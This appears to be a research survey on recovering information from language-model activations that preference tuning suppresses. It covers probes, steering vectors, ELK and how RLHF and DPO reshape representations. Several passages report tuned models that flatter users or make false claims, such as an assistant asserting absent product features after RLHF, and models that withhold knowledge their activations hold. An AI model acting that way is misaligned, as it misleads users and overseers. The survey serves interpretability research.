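# Eliciting suppressed internal reasoning from language model activations without labels

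## Activations, preference tuning and the problem of missing labels

Eliciting suppressed internal reasoning is a branch of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers look for information or intermediate reasoning steps that do not reach a language model's written answer. They examine activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between receiving a prompt and producing the next word. Much of the interest comes from preference tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on human judgements of which of two answers is better. People judge only the text, so the activations may keep information that the text no longer shows. Some methods also work without labels marking which examples are true, because nobody may be able to check the answers to the most important questions.

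Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a small and clean case. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logic questions. Each question listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. Yet a simple classifier, working from the activations at layer 18, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one; guessing gives 0.5.)

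The same experiments give reasons to be cautious about concluding that the model had the right answers and hid them. The network's own numerical preference for YES over NO already ranked the conclusions with a score of 0.89, and moving one cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. With the premises deleted from the input, a classifier still reached 0.82, so part of the signal was how plausible each conclusion sounded. Before instruction tuning, the model also leaned towards YES, so preference training did not create the problem.

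Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it to produce its output, and that the model reasons with it. Information is suppressed if researchers can recover it from the activations but training has made the model unlikely to express it. Hidden reasoning is a stronger notion because it requires intermediate steps that the network computes and uses but does not write down. The logic case supports the first claim but provides little evidence for the other two.

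### From tokens to an answer

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector. The resulting running sum for each token is called the residual stream. An activation h is usually the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

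Each layer adds to the residual stream through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's contribution as a sum over its neurons. Neuron i adds m_i·v_i to the stream, where v_i is a fixed vector and m_i is a strength determined by the input. One layer thus makes thousands of small additions, and the information of interest may be spread over many of them.

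The output layer takes the dot product of the network's final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the results, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling them to sum to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

For a YES-or-NO question, let u be the stored vector for YES minus the stored vector for NO. The margin u·h is positive when the network scores YES higher and negative when it scores NO higher. In Qwen3-0.6B, all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions. The margin can therefore carry information that the answer doesn't express because the cut-off of zero is badly placed. Information can also go unexpressed because it lies at right angles to u, where it has no effect on the choice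 between the two words. Villuri and colleagues found mostly the first case, since the best classifier's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 at 8 billion.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, with weights w and an added constant b. Suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of about 0.69 that the property being probed for holds. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

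A probe's weights usually come from labelled examples. To find a direction for toxicity, Yang and colleagues fitted probes to 561,808 internet comments that people had marked as toxic or not, and the probes classified more than 91% of unseen comments correctly in each of four models. Such accuracy is evidence that a model's activations encode a property, but later layers may not use it.

A steering vector changes the activation instead of measuring it, replacing h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how far to push. With the same h, v = (0.5, 0, −0.5) and α = 2, the new activation is (3, −1, −0.5). The rest of the network then runs on the altered vector. The probe above would now return 3.8 instead of 0.8, but this rise is just α times w·v and would occur even if the rest of the network did not use the direction. Evidence that the network uses it has to come from the model's output.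 When Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.496 to 0.335. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, so the change affected more than toxicity. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same two steps to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. It fits probes to many parts of the network, then steers along the directions they find.

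Steering vectors are often built from contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same question with different answers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared ways of turning such pairs into a vector. Averaging the differences between the two sides worked best on most tasks, but it requires labels showing which side has the wanted behaviour. An alternative that needs no labels is to pool all the activations and take their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. On questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, steering with the average difference gave the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the principal component. The direction of greatest variation can be almost at right angles to the one that separates the two behaviours.

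### What each training stage rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it in the same way on a smaller set of good answers. Each step makes the next token of the example answer more probable. This rewards the model for imitating whoever wrote the examples, including their mistakes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them by predicted approval, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, the version from before preference tuning.

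Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. This trains the model to produce answers like those raters preferred, so an answer's truth affects training only if raters noticed it and took it into account when choosing.

### Approval and accuracy

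Approval and accuracy would be the same target if raters could always recognise the true answer and wanted nothing else, but raters have other preferences too. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), they penalise answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

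Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how far reward models pick up this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies then made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. Preference tuning therefore pushes only some answers away from the truth, and someone looking for suppressed information needs to find the prompts where this happens.

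*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ties such a shift directly to RLHF in a shopping experiment. An assistant built on Llama-3-8B received private information about a product and helped a customer who wanted a particular feature. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the assistant claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the tuned model's responses earning the top rating. The researchers estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and this belief shifted much less than the claims did. The model had stopped reporting the facts more than it had lost track of them. But multiple-choice answers are also outputs, so the comparison shows that two ways of asking give different results and leaves open what the activations contain.

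There is also evidence from activations, but it needs careful reading. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the two figures are not directly comparable because AUC measures ranking and 45.1% is a detection rate at one fixed cut-off. As Qwen3-0.6B showed, the same logits can rank cases well and still have a useless cut-off. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) has a stronger design, using a probe that was fixed before reinforcement learning. The probe still recovered the truth in models whose output had collapsed to a single verdict, although the rewards came from automatic checks rather than human preferences.

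*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) isolates the most convenient case for an experimenter, in which a model gives a correct, checkable answer and changes it once the user states a false opinion. The earlier answer is independent evidence that the information was available to the model. But many questions people want to ask have no checkable answer.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

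*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this difficulty its standard form. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the model's internal state then contains a fact that the footage does not show. The problem, known as ELK, is how to train the model to report that fact.

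In the running example, the cameras monitor a diamond. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts two reporters, components that answer questions from the model's internal state. The direct translator answers using the information in that state about the diamond. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief has stolen the diamond and hacked the cameras to hide the theft, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there. The two reporters give the same answer on every example that people can label correctly, so training on those labels cannot distinguish between them.

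*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives precise definitions of "latent", "truthful" and "honest". A variable is latent if the person asking cannot observe it, whether or not the model can. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable, so a mistaken model can be honest without being truthful. In the paper's example, a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice will show which it learned.

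Feedback on behaviour provably cannot guarantee that training won't produce a model that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable models may produce such a simulator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model will be one. The proof does not establish how often simulators arise in the first case, and it does not cover strategies that choose between models by examining their internals.

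Reading a model's activations does not remove the difficulty. A probe fitted to human labels is a very simple reporter. If the activations contain one direction for "this is true" and another for "people would call this true", and the two agree on all the labelled examples, the labels cannot distinguish them. The probe may then score perfectly in testing but fail on the cases it was built for.

### What "without labels" excludes

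Unsupervised elicitation tries to find the direction from some other property of the activations. In the strict sense, it uses no labels for which examples are true, honest or otherwise correct before the method gives its answer. Researchers therefore cannot fit a probe to human labels or use them to choose the layer, steering strength or cut-off. The second restriction is easy to overlook because these choices are made after the fitting. Researchers may still use labels afterwards to measure how well the method did. "Unsupervised" describes only the elicitation method, since preference tuning has already exposed the model to a great many human judgements.

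Training without labels does not guarantee the right reporter either. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, arguing that the human simulator ignores a hacked camera. The center replied that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without showing whether the diamond was still there.

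Most methods also leave several choices to people, and each can bring in information that the word "unsupervised" seems to exclude:

- The prompts. Someone writes the questions and decides what the two halves of a contrast pair have in common. If the pairs differ in tone as well as in truth, a method can find the tone.
- The named axis. The researcher decides to call the result "truth" or "honesty", and the method may have found something else. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this with texts that varied in both political leaning and factual correctness. Almost all the methods produced labels closer to political leaning, even when the prompt asked about correctness. They tended to find whatever feature stood out most.
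- The layer. Im and Li steered at layer 13 after comparing layers, and chose the multiplier on a validation set. Villuri and colleagues let labelled training examples pick the layer for their probe. Without labels, a researcher has to fix these settings in advance or justify them by some other measure.
- The sign. A direction and its opposite divide the examples in the same way, so the structure of the activations may not reveal which end means "true". The decision is a single bit, but the wrong choice turns every answer round.

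The cut-off also needs outside information, though sometimes very little. For Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues set it at the median margin, using only the fact that half the conclusions were valid, which they knew because they had built the test. This gave 81.0% accuracy, the same as a cut-off fitted to labelled examples.

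## What preference tuning does to information it stops rewarding

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the information behind it, or may have kept the information and changed only how it responds. We can answer part of this question from the mathematics of the training objective, without looking inside the network.

### The optimum under a penalty

Take one prompt and a set of possible answers. Let π_ref(a) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer a, π(a) its probability after tuning, and q(a) its expected reward. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model looks for the π that maximises

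Σ π(a)·q(a) − β·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original and is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

To find the maximum, define π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(q(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives q(a) = β·log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for q(a) turns the objective into

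β·log Z − β·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π*(a)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, usually written without Z as

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(q(a)/β).

DPO has the same optimum if raters' choices follow the statistical model it assumes, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards.

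Suppose the reference model gives a candid answer with probability 0.6 and an evasive one with probability 0.4. Raters give the candid answer a reward of 0 and the evasive answer a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The candid answer keeps its weight of 0.6, since exp(0) = 1, while the evasive answer's weight becomes 0.4 × exp(2), or about 2.96. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives probabilities of about 0.17 for the candid answer and 0.83 for the evasive one. A system that always picks the likelier answer would therefore switch from the candid answer to the evasive one. But if it samples at random, ten attempts will include at least one candid answer about 84% of the time. At β = 0.1, the candid answer's probability falls to about 7 in 100,000, which makes sampling much less useful, though the probability stays above zero for any positive β.

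For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (q(a) − q(b))/β.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the odds between the answers don't change. For example, the evasive answer might have two wordings with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, both with a reward of 1. Tuning raises these probabilities to about 0.62 and 0.21, which is still a ratio of three to one. If the reference model's choice of wording depended on some fact, a tuned model at the optimum must still use that fact.

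The same reasoning applies across prompts. In an idealised case, raters give agreement with the user a reward of 1 and a correction a reward of 0, whether or not the user is right. The reference model agrees 90% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. With β = 0.5, tuning raises these figures to 98.5% and 83%. The model now usually agrees in both cases, but the odds of agreement are still 13.5 times higher when the user is right, as they were before tuning. Its output probabilities therefore still contain information about whether the user is right, even though its most likely answer is the same either way. Real reward models favour agreement only on some prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found.

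Other objectives lack this protection. The optimum of supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the reference model. If the writer of the examples ignored a fact when choosing between answers, nothing in the objective trains the model to use it. In reinforcement learning without the penalty, any mixture of the highest-rewarded answers is optimal. Neither objective determines whether the network keeps the information, so this has to be tested experimentally.

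### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict symbols generated by hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step. In the main process, the unseen state has two independent parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, each with three values. To predict the next symbol well, a network must track how probable each value is given the symbols so far. Together these probabilities form the belief state, which the researchers can calculate exactly using Bayes' rule.

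They trained four-layer transformers to predict the symbols until the loss almost matched the best possible value. Then they added a decision at a special query token, where the network had to name a symbol and earned a reward if that symbol belonged to the current value of the task variable. Each value had two symbols, so two answers always earned the same reward. The pretrained network favored one or the other depending on its belief about the nuisance variable, which did not affect the reward.

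The nuisance belief has one part that affects the prediction of the next symbol and another that affects only predictions of later symbols. Li and colleagues call these parts visible and invisible to the next token. For example, certainty about the middle nuisance state gives the same odds for the next symbol as an even split between the two outer states, but different odds for symbols further ahead.

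They measured three things after tuning, each as a ratio to its value in the pretrained network. They fitted linear probes to the activations and tested them on unseen sequences to see whether the network still represented the nuisance belief. They also measured, without a probe, how much the answer probabilities changed between histories with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols, to see whether the decision still used that belief. The third measure was the share of the activations' variance that the nuisance belief accounted for.

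Information is erased if probes can no longer recover it. It is rerouted if probes still recover it but the decision no longer depends on it. It is rescaled if the network still represents and uses it, but it takes up a smaller share of the variance. Share of variance has to be measured separately because it doesn't reliably show whether probes can recover the information or whether the decision depends on it. A network can shrink a direction at one layer and enlarge it again at the next without changing any output. Li and colleagues did this by hand in a trained network, scaling the nuisance signal to a tenth of its size. The signal's share of the variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, but probe accuracy and the signal's effect on decisions stayed the same.

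| Training | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Used in the decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
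| Supervised fine-tuning with prolonged weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning with β = 0.04 and prolonged weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

With the penalty, the small networks reached the optimum the formula predicts. They preserved the reference model's odds between equally rewarded symbols almost exactly, and their decisions continued to depend on the nuisance belief. But the belief's share of the variance fell to less than a fifth of its original value at β = 0.04, mainly because the networks enlarged the differences that affected the reward.

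Supervised fine-tuning produced the clearest rerouting. In one comparison, the visible part remained 0.98 times as decodable as before, while the decision's dependence on the nuisance belief fell to 0.15 of its earlier value. The dependence fell less, to 0.56, in the same network's prediction of ordinary symbols. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 reached almost the same reward (0.691 against 0.693) without losing any use of the information. The difference therefore arose because the model itself chose between equally good answers in reinforcement learning, whereas whoever wrote the examples made that choice in supervised fine-tuning.

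Without the penalty, the transformers came to output a single symbol for each task value, almost regardless of the nuisance variable. This happened in all 48 runs of a repeat study across random seeds. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, the change began somewhere between β = 0.02 and β = 0.003. The threshold matters because many current reinforcement learning recipes set β to zero, while earlier ones used values such as 0.04 and 0.001.

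None of these methods erased the information within 5,000 training steps. To find out what would, Li and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero unless the training objective counteracts it. Under supervised tuning, the decodable fraction of the invisible part fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end, while that of the visible part was still 0.90. With the penalty, the network kept 0.64 of the invisible part under the same weight decay. Each of these long runs used a single random seed, so the exact values are less certain than the pattern.

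Information can also remain in a form that is hard to use. Li and colleagues froze the tuned networks and trained a new linear output to report the nuisance variable. This training took 154 to 244 steps on the pretrained network and 233 to 432 after training with a penalty. After supervised tuning, it did not succeed within 2,000 steps, even though the least-squares probe recovered most of the information from the same activations. Briefly training a model to report information can therefore fail even when the information is present.

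### From small worlds to language models

The same researchers compared the released base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. They gave each model a stream of symbols from a hidden Markov model it had never seen and probed for the belief state as the model worked out the pattern. The best probe's R², the fraction of variation it explains, changed by at most 0.05 between the base and post-trained versions. For the part of the belief state that the next token does not reveal, R² changed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective rank of the later layers, roughly the number of directions that carry much variance, fell by 12 to 19% between the same checkpoints. Someone who measured only the variance would have concluded that post-training had discarded information.

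Li and colleagues also ran GRPO on the two smaller base models, using a six-letter version of the symbol-naming task. A strong penalty brought the odds between equally rewarded letters back to the base model's within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, the odds first overshot six- to ninefold. In the one run they continued, the odds took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. Without a penalty, the base model's preferences grew ten to twenty times stronger. This is the opposite of what happened in the small transformers, where the preferences stopped depending on the context. The researchers ruled out training length and the choice of which weights to train as explanations, but do not know what causes the difference.

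The evidence for larger models is narrow. It covers one model family and artificial streams, and each decision is a single step that does not affect what the model sees next. Linear probes would also miss information the model still encodes nonlinearly. The reward in these worlds ignored the nuisance variable, whereas a rater may penalise a candid answer. The formula covers such penalties too, but the experiments did not test them.

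*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base, supervised fine-tuned and fully tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. Its truth probe was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe from base Llama classified the tuned model's activations about as well as the tuned model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points on six datasets. Adding the base probe's direction to the tuned model's activations changed the tuned model's TRUE-or-FALSE answers about as effectively as adding the direction from its own probe.

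Refusal changed much more. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests in a test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues also copied activations from one version into the other. The tuned model could usually use the base model's factual representations, but the reverse often failed, so training had added new representations to the old ones.

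These results suggest that a truth direction found before preference tuning is a good starting point for probing the tuned model. But if the direction failed to transfer, that would not show that the information was gone. In Li and colleagues' small networks, training with a penalty rotated the nuisance signal by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fixed before training then failed, but a refitted probe recovered almost all the information. Du and colleagues tested simple, uncontroversial statements with no user to please, so their results do not show how the truth direction behaves when truth and approval conflict.

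### Toxicity after DPO

Preference tuning clearly suppresses toxic language, which researchers can partly trace to individual neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each MLP neuron has a key vector k_i and an output vector v_i, and it fires strongly when the residual stream points in the direction of k_i. Lee and colleagues fitted a toxicity probe and selected the 128 output vectors closest to the probe in direction. Many of these raised the probability of insults and swear words.

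DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, and every parameter vector, including the toxic ones, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons fired less because many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from those neurons' keys. To confirm that the capability remained, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had started.

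That intervention shows that the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity by quieting them. Yang and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which overwrites chosen activations during a run. In four untuned models, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average values after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the whole explanation, the patch would have reduced toxicity as much as DPO does, but it produced only 2.5% to 24% of that reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. The 24% figure came from GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

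The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved the residual stream away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. Patching only the neurons that moved it away brought Llama's score to 0.278 and brought GPT-2 and Mistral-7B below their scores after DPO. Yang and colleagues selected these neurons by the direction of their change, so patching them should have some advantage over DPO. The experiment still confirms that the small shifts add up to an effect comparable to DPO's.

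Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, add some support for a distributed account. They fitted toxicity probes at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. At layer 11, the probe's weight was spread over many dimensions. This layer 11 result is weaker evidence than the patching, because their fitting method penalises large weights and tends to spread them out anyway. Both studies of DPO agree that the training left the toxic capability in the weights, but they disagree about how many neurons take part in avoiding it.

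Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are so small and widespread because training penalized the model for diverging from the reference model. They based this partly on earlier work on fine-tuning without such a penalty, where the changes were much more concentrated. They did not test the explanation by training a version without the penalty.

### Wrappers and the first few tokens

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. A network that could already count a's well but had rarely counted b's could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Many of the networks did this, and the paper calls the added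 step a wrapper.

Three tests supported this explanation. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability to count a's. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. With a little further training on the old task, the network recovered the behaviour faster than a network that had only learned to count b's could learn it. The result depended on the learning rate: the count of a's survived well at a hundredth of the pretraining rate, but at a tenth it became less decodable in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

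Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained to stop including plot twists in children's stories. After one of the training procedures, 12% of stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of training to bring twists back raised this to 56%. The same training raised the rate from 12% to only 31% in a model that had never seen twists in pretraining, so the first model evidently still had the old capability.

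*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a different kind of shallowness in chat models. It compared the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with those of their base models at each position in harmful responses. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Starting the base models' replies with a short apology and refusal reduced the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can thus seem to have learned caution throughout its response when training has mainly changed the first few tokens.

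This is partly because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful continuation, so the reward can do little to change what it would have written next. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that tuned models differ less from base models later in a response, and attributes this to training gradients that weaken as the response goes on.

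Later experiments show that the finding about the first few tokens depends on the training method, so it may not hold for newer models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 when training proceeded in stages. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. Their KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety questions and low on general ones.

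A network can still represent what a text is about when its later outputs change only slightly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart by their activations as the responses grew longer. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal, so probing only those tokens could easily have missed it.

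Some writers conclude more broadly from such findings that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use. This is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters could cite models that learned a task from few examples, while critics cited tasks that needed much more training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not establish that post-training changes only style.

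The effect seems to vary too much with the type of training for one general hypothesis to cover it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) tracked repetition and sycophancy through controlled post-training in several model families. Supervised fine-tuning tended to rewrite the activation patterns linked to each behaviour, while reward training mainly changed how strongly the model used them. This agrees with the rerouting that Li and colleagues found after supervised tuning. However, a change in activation patterns alone cannot show whether information was lost, because the model may still contain the information and use it as before.

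### What remains to elicit

Suppression is easiest to undo when preference tuning has only shifted the output probabilities. If the penalized outputs have kept their original odds relative to each other, repeated sampling or a comparison of logits may be enough to recover the information, and a probe may add little.

Rescaled information is still present and in use, but some unsupervised methods will have trouble finding it. The first principal component may miss it once tuning has reduced its share of the variance. A penalty on large weights can also make a probe less accurate at the smaller scale, so the information looks lost.

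When tuning reroutes information, a probe still reads it from the activations, though the output reveals little of it. Steering along the probe's direction may fail because the later layers no longer respond to that direction when they form the answer. A failed steering experiment is therefore evidence against the model using the information to answer, but the information may still be perfectly readable.

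Once training has erased information, an elicitation method can restore it only by teaching it again. Li and colleagues needed 934 to 1,143 steps of full retraining to restore the nuisance variable in networks that had gone through prolonged weight decay, compared with 429 steps for a network trained from scratch. Fast relearning, as in the story models, is better evidence that some of the information remained.

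Even then, what remains may be a capability rather than a thought. GPT-2's toxic vectors are weights, so they are the same for every prompt. When the residual stream does not align with their keys, those neurons barely fire, so their presence does not mean the model composes an insult and withholds it. Likewise, a model that can still write a plot twist has not necessarily planned one for the story it is writing. Evidence that a model is suppressing information on a given prompt has to come from its activations on that prompt.

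The letter-counting networks come closer to hidden reasoning. They counted the a's, added one and gave the result as the number of b's, without writing down the first count. The probe found that count, and removing a few neurons made the networks output it. But the researchers had designed the task and knew which shortcut to look for.

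## Choosing the claim to test and a model whose hidden content is known

Before fitting a probe, an experimenter has to decide whether a positive result should show that the information is present, that the model uses it, or that the model reasons with it. It is hard to judge an elicitation method on a model whose hidden content nobody knows, so researchers develop methods on test models whose hidden content they put there themselves or can check in some other way.

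### Present, used or reasoned with

A probe gives evidence that activations contain some information if it can predict that information on examples it has not seen. High accuracy is not enough to show that the information is hidden, because the visible text may allow the same prediction. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Probes appeared to predict which conclusions were correct, but ten simple features of the written text, such as length and completeness, did as well or better. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly went wrong by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

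*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result. A probe chose one of four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer had hit the token limit, did so 35 times.

A probe for unexpressed information also has to beat the model's own output probabilities. If these already rank true statements above false ones, a better cut-off is enough and the probe is unnecessary. If they rank statements no better than chance and the probe does well, the activations contain information that the output does not express. If both are near chance, the activations contain no information about truth that a linear probe can detect.

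Villuri and colleagues checked that this comparison can give a negative result. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of an ant's moves on a grid and asked it to judge a claim about where the ant ended up. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so they looked as plausible as the right ones. On paths of four to six moves, the logits had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, hardly better than guessing. On paths of two or three moves, the logits had 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer.

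Evidence that a model uses a piece of information has to come from an intervention. The researcher changes that information inside the network, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, give an example of information that seems to be present but unused. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each with one of five secret words, then gave them requests unrelated to the game. Linear probes still identified the secret word from the activations almost perfectly. Bersia and Gaintseva call this a persistent trace and do not take it as evidence that the model used the word to answer.

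The probe's success may not even show that the word was present. Examples from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could have identified the copy instead of the word. The small networks that Li and colleagues tuned on supervised examples are a cleaner case, because the researchers directly measured how much the decision depended on the nuisance belief. Probes still recovered most of that belief, although the decision had largely stopped depending on it.

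To show that a model reasons with information, researchers must identify an intermediate result and show that the next step operates on it. Suppose, for example, that one of the letter-counting networks from Jain and colleagues' study counts four a's in a string, adds one and answers that there are five b's. Changing the internal count from four to six should then change the answer to seven. If the answer changed to six instead, the network would be using the count but not adding one to it.

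Each claim requires the one before it, but a failed probe does not refute all three, because a network can use information in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

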